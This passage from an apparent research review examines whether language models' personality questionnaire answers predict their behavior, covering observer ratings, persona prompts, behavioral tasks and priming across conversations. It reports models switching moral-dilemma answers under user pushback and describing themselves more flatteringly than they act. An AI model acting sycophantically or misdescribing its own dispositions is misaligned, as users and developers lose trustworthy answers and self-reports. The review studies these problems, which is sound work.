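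Self-reports and observers ranked the three personas in the same order. The prompts help explain this, because they almost state the answers. One high-ADHD prompt describes a character who often loses focus, misplaces things, misses deadlines and interrupts people. A model can repeat those details both when it fills in the scale and when it describes an invented workday. That description is itself a self-report in story form, so both measures show how well the model can elaborate on its prompt. Zou and colleagues' users, by contrast, judged chatbots that were performing a task.

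Without a persona, the self-reports and observer ratings disagreed. The models gave themselves 14.7 points, not far below the moderate persona, while the raters saw almost no symptoms. Of the four conditions, this one is the closest to testing a trained model without a persona. The disagreement may have occurred because the models drifted toward the middle of the scale, as 14.7 points is about 1.2 per item on a scale from 0 to 3.

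A second experiment followed the personas through 18-turn conversations with a neutral partner. Between turns 6 and 18, observer ratings of the high-ADHD personas fell from 17.5 to 14.0, but their self-reports barely changed (28.2 and 28.4), so a questionnaire given at the end of the conversation would not have shown the drop. The ratings fell by 5.5 points for GPT 5.1 and 1.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues note that the conversations may have drifted away from topics that would reveal ADHD, or that the raters may have judged longer texts differently.

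Fine-tuned traits might last longer than prompted ones in a long conversation, because the trained weights affect every token and don't depend on an increasingly distant prompt. They might also fade as the conversation becomes less like the training data. Experiments with prompted personas can't establish whether either happens.

### What agreement between judges can hide

Several model raters who agree can still share the same mistake. Suppose each rating contains an error common to all raters, with SD s, and a separate error of its own, with SD e. The error in the average of k ratings then has an SD of

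√(s² + e²/k).

With shared error s = 0.5 and separate error e = 1, the error of the average rating is 1.12 for one rater, 0.63 for seven and 0.56 for fifteen, and it never falls below 0.50. This resembles the leveling off that Huang and Hadfi found after five to seven observers. All their observers were copies of the model they were rating, so they could easily share errors. Once the average is stable, the separate errors have mostly canceled, but the shared error could still be large.

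Using judges from different companies may help, but these models learn from much of the same text and are trained in similar ways to act as assistants. Contreras's results for responsiveness may reflect this overlap. Self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but at 0.18 with people's, even though people and judges agreed fairly well. Response length, formatting and exclamation marks didn't explain the difference. He raises the possibility that models learn a common standard of how a helpful assistant sounds and apply it both when describing themselves and when judging others.

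The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.042) and wouldn't be significant after correcting for the five factors tested. People also rated far fewer responses than the judges did, and correcting for the noise in their ratings raises the figure from 0.18 to 0.26. There is still a practical risk, because a developer who checked this self-report only against model judges would have concluded that it worked.

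Judges can also rank texts similarly but disagree about how much of a trait the texts show. In the long ADHD conversations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the high-ADHD personas an average of 19.0 points and GPT 5.1 gave them 10.0. If a developer switched judges between testing the original model and the trained one, the difference in scores could be mistaken for an effect of training. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues also let Claude, GPT and Gemini rate their own output, which Contreras avoided.

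Surface features affect both kinds of rater. Verbosity ratings from Contreras's judges had a correlation of 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. People also rated models as less guarded when their responses used typical refusal phrases more often (a correlation of −0.42). He suspects that his phrase list mostly picked up polite deflections. If so, readers may not see a courteous refusal as guarded. People's impressions also depend on what they believe about the author, as the readers of GPT-4's stories showed.

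Human ratings are therefore the better standard, but they don't measure a trait perfectly. Individual raters in Contreras's study often disagreed about the same response, especially on responsiveness and deference, and a usable score for each model required averaging many ratings.

### Rating a model after trait training

Vu and colleagues had psychologists rate text from trained models, but they compared the ratings with the trait levels they had set, not with the models' questionnaire answers. A direct test would collect observer ratings and questionnaire answers for three copies of one model: one trained to be high in a trait, one trained to be low in it, and one without trait training. The prompts would include no persona. The raters would use a copy for ordinary tasks, without knowing which one it was, and then rate it.

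Zou and colleagues' results suggest choosing tasks where the trait can show. Teaching a topic revealed almost nothing about conscientiousness, while travel planning produced a 1.4-point difference between the prompts for high and low levels of the trait. The tasks should also allow more than one reasonable response. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* handles this by comparing self-reports only with scenarios in which fewer than 70% of people agreed on what to do.

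Reliable scores also require enough ratings. In Contreras's study, with about 37 ratings per model, the reliability of people's scores ranged from 0.31 for verbosity to 0.62 for guardedness. By the Spearman-Brown formula, reaching 0.80 would take about 330 ratings per model for verbosity and 90 for guardedness, spread over many different responses. Fewer ratings might be enough for copies of a model trained toward opposite extremes of a trait, because they should differ more than ordinary released models do.

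Even with enough ratings, people might judge a copy more by its tone than by what it offered or recommended. Laboratory tasks like those Han and colleagues used avoid this problem by scoring the model's choice instead of a reader's impression.

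## Questionnaires paired with behavioral tasks

When researchers give the same model a questionnaire and a behavioral task, the results often disagree, and how much they disagree depends on the task. In Han and colleagues' experiments, persona prompts barely changed behavior. In a later benchmark, whose designers first tested the tasks on people, persona prompts moved decisions much of the way toward the target. None of the models in these studies had trait fine-tuning.

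### Cards, word pairs, confidence and moral dilemmas

Han and colleagues gave 18 models two questionnaires, the BFI and a test of self-regulation, which is the ability to control impulses and work toward goals. Six were base models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, trained only to predict text. Six were the assistant versions of those models, and six were larger assistants (Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 405B, Qwen2.5 72B, Qwen3 235B, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o).

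Only the 12 assistants did the behavioral tasks, which produced five scores.

| Task | What the model does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Columbia Card Task | Says how many of 32 cards it will turn over | Risk-taking |
| Word association | Assigns one of two groups, such as "Black" or "White", to words such as "peace" and "violence" | Stereotyping |
| Factual questions | Answers in one word and rates its confidence from 0 to 10 | Overconfidence, from confidence and accuracy |
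| Factual questions, second look | Sees its own answer and rates its confidence again | Inconsistency between the two ratings |
| Moral dilemmas | Answers yes or no, then answers again after a user states the opposite view | Sycophancy, the share of answers it switches |

The word task is based on the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair words with groups. In the text version, the model states its pairings directly and there are no reaction times, so it can give a balanced answer on purpose. Han and colleagues treat the two confidence scores as measures of honesty, but a model's overconfidence also depends on how much it knows.

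### Steadier self-reports after ordinary training

On the questionnaires, the assistant versions described themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic than the base models did. Their answers also varied 40% to 66% less between runs, depending on the measure. The drop in variability was significant for five of the six scores, but not for agreeableness.

The assistants' scores were also more consistent across the questionnaires. Higher self-regulation was associated with higher conscientiousness, agreeableness and openness and with lower neuroticism, as it is in people. In the base models, only conscientiousness and agreeableness were clearly linked to self-regulation. But agreement between two questionnaires is not evidence about behavior, and it could come from a general tendency to give flattering answers.

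The base models never did the behavioral tasks, so these experiments can't show whether assistant training changed behavior as well as self-description. Assistant training also had no target personality, and the persona experiments below, which did have one, left the weights unchanged. Even combined, the two sets of results therefore don't establish that training changes only how models describe themselves, though Han and colleagues come close to that conclusion when they write that current methods "shape outputs rather than dispositions".

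### Links between traits and tasks

As described earlier, about 24% of the associations between a self-reported trait and a task score were significant, and 52% of those were in the direction expected in people. If self-reports and behavior were unrelated, only about 5% should have been significant. Either the two were related, in directions that differed between models, or the significance tests were too lenient for 27 similar runs per model.

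The results also differed by trait.

| Self-reported trait | All links in the human direction | Links that were significant | Significant links in the human direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 50% | 32% | 42% |
| Conscientiousness | 52% | 27% | 50% |
| Extraversion | 58% | 20% | 55% |
| Agreeableness | 62% | 27% | 75% |
| Neuroticism | 45% | 18% | 30% |
| Self-regulation | 55% | 20% | 58% |

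Agreeableness did best. It had 60 links (12 models times five scores), so the percentages correspond to 16 significant links, 12 of them in the human direction. If the direction of each significant link were random, at least 12 of 16 would match the human direction about 4% of the time. But with six traits, at least one would do that well by chance about 21% of the time, so the result is only weak evidence.

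The largest models were the main exception to the overall pattern. The smaller Llama and Qwen models matched the human direction in 43% to 50% of their links, compared with 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B. Only Qwen3 235B had a confidence interval entirely above 50%.

For Qwen3 235B, 82% means that 23 of the 28 links with a clear expected direction matched it. Independent coin flips would produce at least that many matches about once in 2,200 tries, but these links are not independent. The six self-report scores tend to rise and fall together, and most of the expected directions pair a desirable trait with desirable behavior. If the model happened to give slightly more desirable responses on both the questionnaires and the tasks in one run, many links could match at once. If each of the five task scores counted as a single coin flip, at least one of 12 models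 would match on all five about a third of the time. Han and colleagues allowed for some of this dependence by resampling whole traits or whole tasks, so the exception may be real, but it needs repeating on other large models.

The links between self-reported agreeableness and behavior also differed between large and small models. Across the six large models, higher agreeableness went with more sycophancy, less overconfidence and steadier confidence ratings, all significant and in the same direction as in humans. Across the six small models, higher agreeableness went with less sycophancy. These pooled results may mostly reflect differences between a handful of models, but they make it risky to apply the overall 52% figure to larger models, including those released since.

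### What the persona prompts changed

In the persona experiment described earlier, Han and colleagues compared default runs with three styles of agreeable prompt, such as "You are a character who is agreeable, supportive, compassionate." In the result they highlight, the coefficient was 3.95 for self-reported agreeableness and 0.03 for sycophancy.

The regression uses a score to predict whether a run had the persona, so its coefficients don't measure how far the scores moved. A coefficient β means that a score one standard deviation higher multiplies the odds of the persona by e^β. This factor is about 52 for the self-report questionnaire and 1.03 for sycophancy on the moral dilemmas, so of the two, only the questionnaire score is a useful predictor of the persona.

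The 0.03 estimate is fairly precise, since its p-value of 0.67 implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.11 to 0.17. But the coefficient reached 0.32 in one comparison, which corresponds to a difference of at most about 0.3 SD between persona and default runs if the scores are normally distributed. A human correlation of 0.12, the overall figure for agreeableness in economic games, would predict the same difference between people 2.5 SD apart in agreeableness. The strongest prompt effect was therefore not clearly smaller than a human one, while the weakest was about zero. In a plain-language summary for the 2026 conference version, Han and colleagues wrote that the prompts had a "much weaker effect" on behavior, which describes this range better than "no effect."

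Han and colleagues also didn't test a disagreeable persona, whose behavior could have differed more from the assistants' agreeable default. The results may also depend on whether both tests take place in the same session. A follow-up, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, found that the link between self-reports and sycophancy disappeared when the tests took place in separate sessions.

The second experiment used the card task and a self-regulation persona with words such as "disciplined" and "focused". The persona was easy to detect from self-reported self-regulation (coefficients of 2.2 to 2.9) and even easier from conscientiousness (4.2 to 4.8). It had no significant effect on risk-taking in any of the three styles (coefficients of −0.14 to 0.20).

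The card task may be a poor place to look for such an effect, because the prompt tells the model to maximize its points. Suppose 31 cards each add 10 points, and one card subtracts 100 and ends the game. Another card raises the expected score until the model has turned over 21 good cards. Ten good cards and the bad one then remain, so the expected gain from the next card is zero, and after that it is negative. A model that can work this out has a reason to answer 21 with any persona. A disciplined player might follow the calculation more carefully, but that wouldn't always mean turning over fewer cards.

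### Tasks tried on people first

Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026) chose the tasks in *ActTraitBench* by testing them on people. They started from the BFI-2, a newer version of the BFI that divides each Big Five trait into three narrower facets, and wrote a short scenario for each facet they wanted to measure. The scenario for aesthetic sensitivity, a facet of openness, has the player buying a plain but well-made cup for 99 points. The player says how many extra points, from 0 to 99, they would pay for an artistic upgrade that doesn't improve how the cup works, and explains the choice in about 50 words.

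GPT-5.4 scored the number and the explanation together on a scale from 1 to 5. Yang and colleagues then checked whether human participants' scores correlated with their BFI-2 answers. They rewrote or replaced scenarios that failed and tested again with more participants. After three rounds, 11 scenarios had significant correlations.

| Trait | Facets, with the correlation between task and questionnaire in people |
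|---|---|
| Extraversion | Sociability 0.53, assertiveness 0.36 |
| Conscientiousness | Productiveness 0.54, organization 0.41 |
| Openness | Aesthetic sensitivity 0.41, curiosity 0.36 |
| Neuroticism | Depression 0.33, anxiety 0.32, emotional volatility 0.30 |
| Agreeableness | Compassion 0.28, trust 0.21 |

These correlations are high for a trait and a single choice, and the selection process probably inflated them. To be significant, a correlation had to reach about 0.20 in the nine scenarios with 94 participants and 0.29 in the two with 47, so the scenarios for trust and volatility only just passed. A task with no real link to its facet would pass at least one of three independent rounds about 7% of the time. About one of the 15 facets would therefore pass by chance, which is too few to explain the 11 that did. But keeping only the scenarios that pass favors those whose correlations happened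 to come out high. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend testing the final set on new people.

The scoring also makes the tasks more like the questionnaire. GPT-5.4 was given the facet's definition and sample BFI-2 items when it scored each response. If a model explains that art matters a great deal to it, the explanation is a self-description, but it counts toward the "behavioral" score. On 200 responses, 98.5% of GPT-5.4's scores were within one level of those from four human annotators. This is good evidence that the scoring was accurate, but the annotators used the same instructions, so they were also scoring the explanation. Using only the number of points would give a purer measure of choice.

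### Gaps in models without a persona

Yang and colleagues then gave the BFI-2 and the tasks to 14 models in separate conversations. They defined the gap between self-report and decisions as

G = (1/5) × Σ (K − D)²,

where K is the self-reported score on a trait, D is the decision score, and the sum runs over the Big Five. They averaged G over three runs. People had a gap of 0.445, equivalent to a difference of about 0.67 points on a 5-point scale. Eleven of the 14 models had a larger gap, up to 2.17 for MiniMax M2.5.

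The four models with the largest gaps also gave the most flattering self-reports, with the lowest neuroticism and the highest conscientiousness. GLM-5 rated its neuroticism at 1.08, but its decisions scored 3.39, somewhat above the human average of 2.89. Qwen3 1.7B had the smallest gap, 0.189, because most of its scores on both tests were near the middle of the scale, so a small gap doesn't always mean that a model is consistent.

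Part of the gap may come from how Yang and colleagues adjusted the decision scores. They replaced each score from GPT-5.4 with the average questionnaire score of people at the same position in the human ranking. If a fifth of people earned the top score, a model with the top score would receive the average of the highest fifth of people's questionnaire scores, which is probably below 5. The model's own questionnaire score could still reach 5, so a model that described itself as perfectly calm and always chose the calmest option could show a gap.

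In the Qwen3 family, the gap grew from 0.234 at 8 billion parameters to 1.541 for a 235-billion-parameter version that reasons before answering. This is compatible with the 82% match for Qwen3 235B in Han and colleagues' study, because that figure measures whether self-reports and behavior rise and fall together across runs, while G measures whether they are at the same level. A model's self-rated calmness could be two points too high in every run, and its behavior could still be slightly calmer in the runs where that rating is highest.

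### Personas that moved decisions partway

In the persona experiment, Yang and colleagues prompted each model to be high or low in one trait, with a target score of 4 for high and 2 for low, and measured how far its self-reports and decisions were from the target. In 12 of the 14 models, the decisions were further from the target than the self-reports. The table shows some of the models and the average for all 14.

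| Model | Average miss, self-report | Average miss, decisions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.12 | 0.55 |
| GLM-5 | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| All 14 models | 0.44 | 0.59 |

The count of 12 overstates how uniform the pattern was. In five of those models, including GPT-4o, the two misses differed by less than 0.06 points. The difference was large mainly in some newer models, whose self-reports matched the target almost exactly.

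The personas also shifted decisions, though less than they shifted self-reports. A score that ignored the persona and stayed fixed anywhere between the low target of 2 and the high target of 4 would miss them by 1.0 on average. Decisions missed by an average of 0.59, which is about 40% less, while self-reports missed by 56% less.

One likely reason for the difference is that a questionnaire item names the trait and a scenario doesn't. To act on a persona low in aesthetic sensitivity, a model has to recognize that the cup question is about art and infer what such a person would pay. Yang and colleagues tested a prompt that guides the model through these steps by asking which traits it has, which of them matter in the situation and how to act consistently with them. The prompt reduced the gap in 12 of 13 models, by 21% on average. In a comparison on seven models, it reduced G by 0.42, a simple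 reminder of the persona reduced G by 0.33, and ordinary step-by-step reasoning increased G by 0.06.

The reminder's success suggests that models often fail to apply a persona they could apply. A less favorable reading is that a model that has just stated its traits picks whatever answer matches the statement. Either explanation fits the results of a further test, in which the average gap in seven models fell from 0.89 to 0.42 when the questionnaire and the tasks shared one conversation. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5 accounted for nearly 90% of the drop, and one model's gap grew slightly. A developer who tests both in the same conversation could therefore greatly overestimate how consistent a model would be in ordinary use.

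### Choosing, advising and doing

A model can also behave differently depending on whether it is choosing for itself, advising someone or completing a task. *Your LLM, Your Style* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares these settings using 3,200 scenarios written for the study, which cover 20 patterns of behavior based on existing questionnaires, including organization, financial risk, giving in to pressure, modesty and acting rashly when upset. Each pattern appears in four settings: making a first-person choice, giving everyday advice, giving advice about a task, and carrying out a task.

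Every scenario has two options that a sensible person might choose. In one about organization, six bags of groceries sit on the kitchen counter and floor, and the model can sort them now or leave them and take things out as needed. Liu and colleagues ran these scenarios on open-weight models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families. They also included versions of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on good and bad medical data, but that training did not target a personality trait.

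They compared a model's rating on each questionnaire with how often it chose an option in the matching task, after converting both to a scale from 0 to 100. The average gap was 22.7 points, and a fifth of the gaps were at least 40 points. The largest, 47.5 points, was for acting rashly when upset. Models often described themselves as more impulsive than their choices were.

Some of this gap comes from comparing a rating with a frequency. A model that rates itself 2 out of 5 for impulsiveness scores 25 points on the questionnaire. If it then chooses the careful option in every scenario, it scores 0 there, which leaves a gap of 25 points even though "not very impulsive" is a fair description of its behavior. A self-rating of 3 would produce a gap of 50 points. Researchers would avoid this problem if they checked whether models that rate themselves as more impulsive also choose the impulsive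 option more often.

The format of a self-report alone can also change how models rank. Contreras tested 25 models with two forms of self-report about the same tendencies, direct statements and multiple-choice scenarios. The two forms ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07.

Liu and colleagues compared the four settings without relying on a questionnaire. Each model had a profile of 20 scores in each setting, and profiles from different settings correlated at 0.76 on average, ranging from 0.37 to 0.97. Advice about everyday life and advice about tasks were the most alike, at 0.89. First-person choices and task execution correlated at only 0.63, so a model's choices for itself were a weaker guide to how it carried out tasks.

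Even these correlations may overstate how consistent the models were. A high score means choosing the careful option for seven of the patterns, such as organization, and the risky option for the other 13. A model that tended to choose the careful option in every setting would score high on those seven and low on the other 13 each time, so its profiles would correlate strongly even if no more specific tendencies carried over.

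For each pattern, the highest and lowest scores across the four settings differed by 23.4 points on average. The settings clearly matter, but this range overstates how much. It is about as large as the gap with the questionnaire partly because it compares the extremes of four scores, which naturally differ by more than a typical pair. If the scores follow a bell curve, two settings would usually differ by about 13 points. Each pattern also had only 40 scenarios per setting. If a model chose an option 20% of the time in every setting, chance differences between scenarios would still produce a range of about 13 points.

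In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, models often endorsed thinking before acting and then recommended impulsive actions to users, but in Liu and colleagues' scenarios, models were less impulsive than they claimed. The models, questions and scoring all differ, so neither result refutes the other. Together, they make it hard to correct a questionnaire score by assuming that models always describe themselves too favorably.

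### Whether the links hold in people

Han and colleagues did not check their expected links by giving their versions of the tasks to people, and some of the research behind those links is only distantly related to the tasks. For the link between agreeableness and sycophancy, they cite a 2008 paper by Nettle and Liddle on agreeableness and theory of mind, the ability to infer what others think and feel. Other sources for the same link concern how applicants present themselves in job interviews. Applicants have an obvious incentive to flatter an interviewer, but there may be no incentive to change a yes to a no on a moral dilemma.

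The expected link between neuroticism and stereotyping is also doubtful. One of the sources is about stereotype threat rather than holding stereotypes about others. In stereotype threat, people perform worse because they fear confirming a stereotype about their own group.

Even a well-chosen behavioral task may correlate only weakly with the questionnaire it is paired with. Liu and colleagues cite a 2020 review by Dang, King and Inzlicht, in which people's self-reports and behavioral measures of the same quality correlated at between about 0 and 0.20. The qualities included self-control and risk preference, which are close to what Han and colleagues tested in their second persona experiment. If a disciplined persona doesn't change how a model plays the card game, the result may therefore match the human pattern.

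These problems weaken the persona results more than they weaken the 52% figure. If 20% of the expected directions were wrong, a model that followed the human pattern perfectly would still match 80% of them. It would score 52% only if nearly half were wrong. A few badly chosen links can't explain a score that low, although noise in small samples would lower it further.

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* similarly criticizes this research as a whole because many tasks use items whose links to the traits nobody has independently checked. Yang and colleagues come closest to answering this criticism, despite the selection problem and the use of explanations in their scores. Their participants all answered in Chinese and came from a fairly uniform group, so the links may differ in other languages and groups. Even a well-established link in people might not exist in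 a language model.

### Behaviors that training may hold in place

A persona might also fail to change behavior because earlier training has fixed the response. A model trained to avoid racial stereotypes may give balanced answers on the word task with any personality in its prompt. Its questionnaire scores could still change, because that training doesn't stop it from claiming to be rude or anxious. Contreras also suggests that assistant training may teach models to describe themselves as careful, however cautious they are in practice. Liu and colleagues argue that training models to be friendly removes much of the variation that human questionnaires were designed to detect. No one has tested either explanation directly.

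There is good evidence that models' choices vary little. For *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, ten people said which of two actions they preferred in each of 2,262 scenarios, and 25 models advised a user who wanted a clear recommendation. Even when people were evenly divided, a model's 20 sampled answers agreed with one another more than 91% of the time on average. Answers from ten different model families agreed at least 83% of the time. Such uniform choices leave little natural variation for a questionnaire to predict. Safety training can't be the only cause of this uniformity, because many of the scenarios have nothing to do with safety.

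Steering can change a model's choices even when they are uniform. Without intervention, the models in Liu and colleagues' steering experiments chose the riskier or less controlled option 21.3% of the time. Adding a direction to their internal activations raised this to 82.7%, and reversing the direction lowered it to 9.6%. Nearly all the answers remained readable. Liu and colleagues derived the directions from first-person scenarios, but the effect carried over to other settings. The difference between adding and reversing the direction was 80 percentage points for first-person choices, 72 for everyday advice, 74 for task advice and 67 for task execution.

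Training had therefore given these models a strong default without removing their ability to behave differently. Trait fine-tuning might shift that default where a persona prompt fails, but steering results can't establish that it does. Running the behavioral tasks on base models and their assistant versions, with the same personas, would test the role of earlier training more directly. If the personas changed only the base models' behavior, assistant training would probably explain why they fail on the assistant versions.

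Steering can also produce the intended choice for an unintended reason. Liu and colleagues derived one set of directions from written reasons for each option and another from the final answers. In the grocery scenario, both led Llama 3.1 8B to leave the bags unpacked. With the direction based on reasons, the model's explanation was that this felt more spontaneous and flexible. With the direction based on answers, its explanation was that it wasn't in the mood and that searching through the bags later was no big deal. A task that records only the choice would score both versions as equally organized, although the second might also neglect work that a spontaneous person would finish.

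## Whether the questionnaire or the model is at fault

Some mismatches between questionnaire scores and task behavior may come from the questionnaire. A Big Five score summarizes behavior across many situations, while each task records one kind of choice. Mischel objected that such summaries predict single acts poorly even in people, so an ordinary offer in one bargaining game doesn't clearly contradict an agreeable self-description.

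Researchers can test this explanation by asking a model about the exact act it is about to perform. If its answers predict what it does, the broad questionnaire was the problem; otherwise, the model's self-descriptions are a poor guide at any level of detail. Kocielnik and colleagues ran this test in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) and found that how well the model's answers predicted its behavior depended mostly on whether it could still see them when it acted.

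### Asking about one act

Their specific questions come from the Theory of Planned Behavior, which the psychologist Icek Ajzen developed in the 1980s. According to the theory, people usually do what they intend, and three judgments shape the intention. Attitude is whether the person thinks the act would be good or pleasant. Subjective norm is the social pressure they feel to do it. Perceived behavioral control is how capable they feel of doing it. Perceived control can also predict the act directly, since a smoker may intend to quit and still be unable to.

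The questions have to match the act closely. Ajzen's *Constructing a Theory of Planned Behavior Questionnaire* defines an act by its target, action, context and time. In his example, a researcher asks surgery patients whether they intend to exercise for at least 20 minutes, three times a week, for the next three months, rather than whether they are active people. After three months, the researcher asks whether they did.

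Such questions predict behavior much better than broad traits do. Armitage and Conner (2001), in *Efficacy of the Theory of Planned Behaviour*, pooled 185 studies and counted only behavior measured after the questionnaire. Intention correlated with behavior at 0.47 on average, over 48 tests. Intention also correlated with attitude at 0.49, perceived control at 0.43 and norm at 0.34. *The theory of planned behaviour and discrete food choices*, a meta-analysis, found a similar correlation between intention and behavior, 0.45 over 60 tests. By the sample-size formula given earlier, a study needs about 33 people to detect a correlation of 0.47, but about 540 to detect the correlation of 0.12 between agreeableness and prosocial choices in games.

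Most of the studies that measured behavior relied on people's own reports of it. When researchers observed the behavior or took it from records, intention and perceived control together predicted it less well, with a multiple correlation of 0.44 instead of the 0.55 found for self-reported behavior. Changing an intention may also change behavior less than the correlation suggests. McDermott (2016) cites a meta-analysis of 47 experiments that tested this and describes the evidence as less convincing than the correlation. Trait fine-tuning is also an intervention, so a trained model that states a new intention won't necessarily act on it.

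### Two items for the same task

The sycophancy task differs greatly from the questionnaire items for agreeableness. In the task, a user disagrees with the model's answer to a moral dilemma. One of the Big Five items for agreeableness is "is helpful and unselfish with others", which is not about dilemmas or disagreement. To predict sycophancy from that item, a researcher has to assume that agreeable respondents give in to disagreement more often.

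One of the specific items begins "I intend to follow independent judgement consistently when answering moral dilemmas". If a model rates it 7 out of 7, the model's answers to the dilemmas can confirm or refute that rating. But unlike the Big Five item, this item also mentions a way to behave, which could serve as a hint to the model.

### Eleven models and four tasks

Kocielnik and colleagues tested 11 assistant models without trait fine-tuning, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 235B. The four tasks were versions of those in *The Personality Illusion*: the card game, moral dilemmas, factual questions with confidence ratings, and word pairs.

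Each task had its own items about two contrasting strategies, such as judging independently and deferring to the user when uncertain. A model rated 13 statements about one strategy, covering attitude, norm, control and intention, and its behavior was scored on how closely it followed that strategy. The Big Five questionnaire was the same for every task.

They then varied two features of the setup:

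- **Conversation:** the questionnaire and the task either shared one conversation or took place in separate ones.
- **Source of variation:** each model ran either under 27 technical settings (three short system prompts, three temperatures and three random seeds) or under 30 persona prompts.

Each model produced about 54 pairs of self-report and behavior per task, from 27 settings and two strategies. Kocielnik and colleagues calculated the correlation within each model, then averaged the correlations across models. The table shows the results for the technical settings. The self-report is intention in every row except honesty, where it is attitude.

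| Task | The two strategies | One conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game (risk-taking) | Avoiding losses, seeking gains | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Moral dilemmas (sycophancy) | Independent judgment, deferring when uncertain | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Factual questions (honesty) | Calibrated confidence, stable confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Word pairs (implicit bias) | Unbiased sorting, fast intuitive sorting | −0.59 | −0.66 |

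### What specific questions predicted in one conversation

Within one conversation, intentions predicted behavior at 0.40 across the first three tasks, which involve deliberate choices. Kocielnik and colleagues call this human-level. The Big Five traits they expected to matter never exceeded 0.07 in the expected direction. On its face, this difference supports the objection to broad questionnaires.

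The comparison with people favors the model, however. Armitage and Conner's 0.47 comes from differences between people whose behavior researchers measured later, often after months. In contrast, the model acted with its answers still in its context, and the 0.40 comes from differences between runs of that same model. Giving the questionnaire and the behavioral task in separate conversations is closer to the human design.

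Much of the 0.40 correlation also reflects the contrast between the two strategies. In every task except the card game, each model's results formed two clusters, one per strategy, with no smooth trend within either. Kocielnik and colleagues compared matched runs to test whether larger differences in intention went with larger differences in behavior. For sycophancy, the correlation fell from 0.47 to −0.02. Models behaved differently after items about independence than after items about deference, but how strongly they endorsed each strategy did not predict their behavior. In the card game, the same comparison raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.46, so the strength of the stated intention did matter there.

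The test of the Big Five was weak as well. A random seed or a slightly different system prompt is unlikely to make a model more agreeable. When a model filled in the Big Five questionnaire twice under the same settings, in two conversations, the variations in its scores correlated at only 0.01 to 0.10, depending on the trait. The differences between runs were almost entirely noise, and scores that vary only by chance can't correlate with behavior, even if the model has a stable trait. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation between agreeableness and sycophancy, from −0.09 to 0.21, also includes the human figure of 0.12.

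Persona prompts made one trait, openness, vary more reliably, raising its correlation between conversations from 0.01 to 0.61. With these prompts, openness correlated with risk-taking at 0.21 within one conversation, compared with 0.06 under the technical settings. That is as large as most human correlations between traits and single behaviors. It was the highest correlation among several trait–task pairs, so it may be due to chance, but it is a reason not to dismiss the Big Five based on the other figures.

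Comparing whole models gave mixed results. Models with higher average self-reported neuroticism scores took less risk, as expected, with a standardized coefficient of 0.63. Models with higher self-reported openness scores showed more implicit bias, the opposite of what is expected in people. Eleven models are too few to establish either relationship. But copies of a model trained toward opposite ends of a trait differ in their average scores, so they are more like different models than like runs of one model under different seeds.

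### Two explanations for a link

A model's questionnaire answers can match its behavior for two reasons. The first is a common cause, where some stable state of the model, such as a learned tendency to defer, shapes both its answers and its behavior. The second is priming, where the questionnaire remains in the conversation and influences the choice that follows. Only a common cause would let a developer use the answers to predict behavior in later conversations that don't start with a questionnaire.

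Suppose the stable state affects self-report with strength a and behavior with strength b, and the visible questionnaire adds an effect of strength c. If all three variables are measured in standard deviations, the correlations are approximately

r(one conversation) = ab + c

r(separate conversations) = ab.

Separating the conversations removes the priming effect, c, and leaves ab, so the difference between the two correlations estimates c. For sycophancy, c is about 0.54 and ab is about zero. For honesty, c is about 0.14 and ab is about 0.53. In the card game, the estimate of c is 0.10, with a confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.26, so c could be zero.

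A low correlation between self-report and behavior in separate conversations could also mean that the self-report had changed. Kocielnik and colleagues checked this by correlating each measure with itself across the two setups. Self-reports about sycophancy were fairly consistent (0.59), but sycophantic behavior was not (−0.02). Qwen3 235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 almost reversed their behavior. The models still described themselves in similar terms, but their behavior no longer matched those descriptions.

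The average behavior of the 11 models shows how strongly a questionnaire can affect the task that follows it.

| Earlier in the conversation | Dilemma answers switched | Cards turned over, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| No questionnaire | 55% | 8.9 |
| Big Five questionnaire | 17% | 13.2 |
| Items about independent judgment, or avoiding losses | 0% | 8.1 |
| Items about deferring, or seeking gains | 43% | 18.9 |

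After the questionnaire items about independence, the models almost never gave way to the user. A developer who tested sycophancy in that conversation would have concluded the problem was solved, although the same models gave way more than half the time without the questionnaire.

The Big Five row is more surprising, because that questionnaire doesn't mention dilemmas or cards. Even the items about deferring left the switching rate below 55%. The content of the items therefore can't fully explain the results. Perhaps a conversation that opens like a psychology experiment leads a model to act like a careful participant, but this experiment can't test that.

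It also can't separate the effect of a model's answers from the effect of the questions. In the matched comparison for sycophancy, the strength of the answers didn't matter, which suggests that the questions had the effect. A researcher could check by keeping the questions in the conversation and replacing the model's ratings with random ones. If behavior stayed the same, the wording of the questions would be influencing it, much as an instruction would.

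### Which links survived

Combining all four tasks, Kocielnik and colleagues found that only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive link in separate conversations. The link fell from 0.75 to 0.65 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and rose from 0.38 to 0.66 for Llama 3.3 70B. It fell most for Qwen3 235B, from 0.72 to −0.14.

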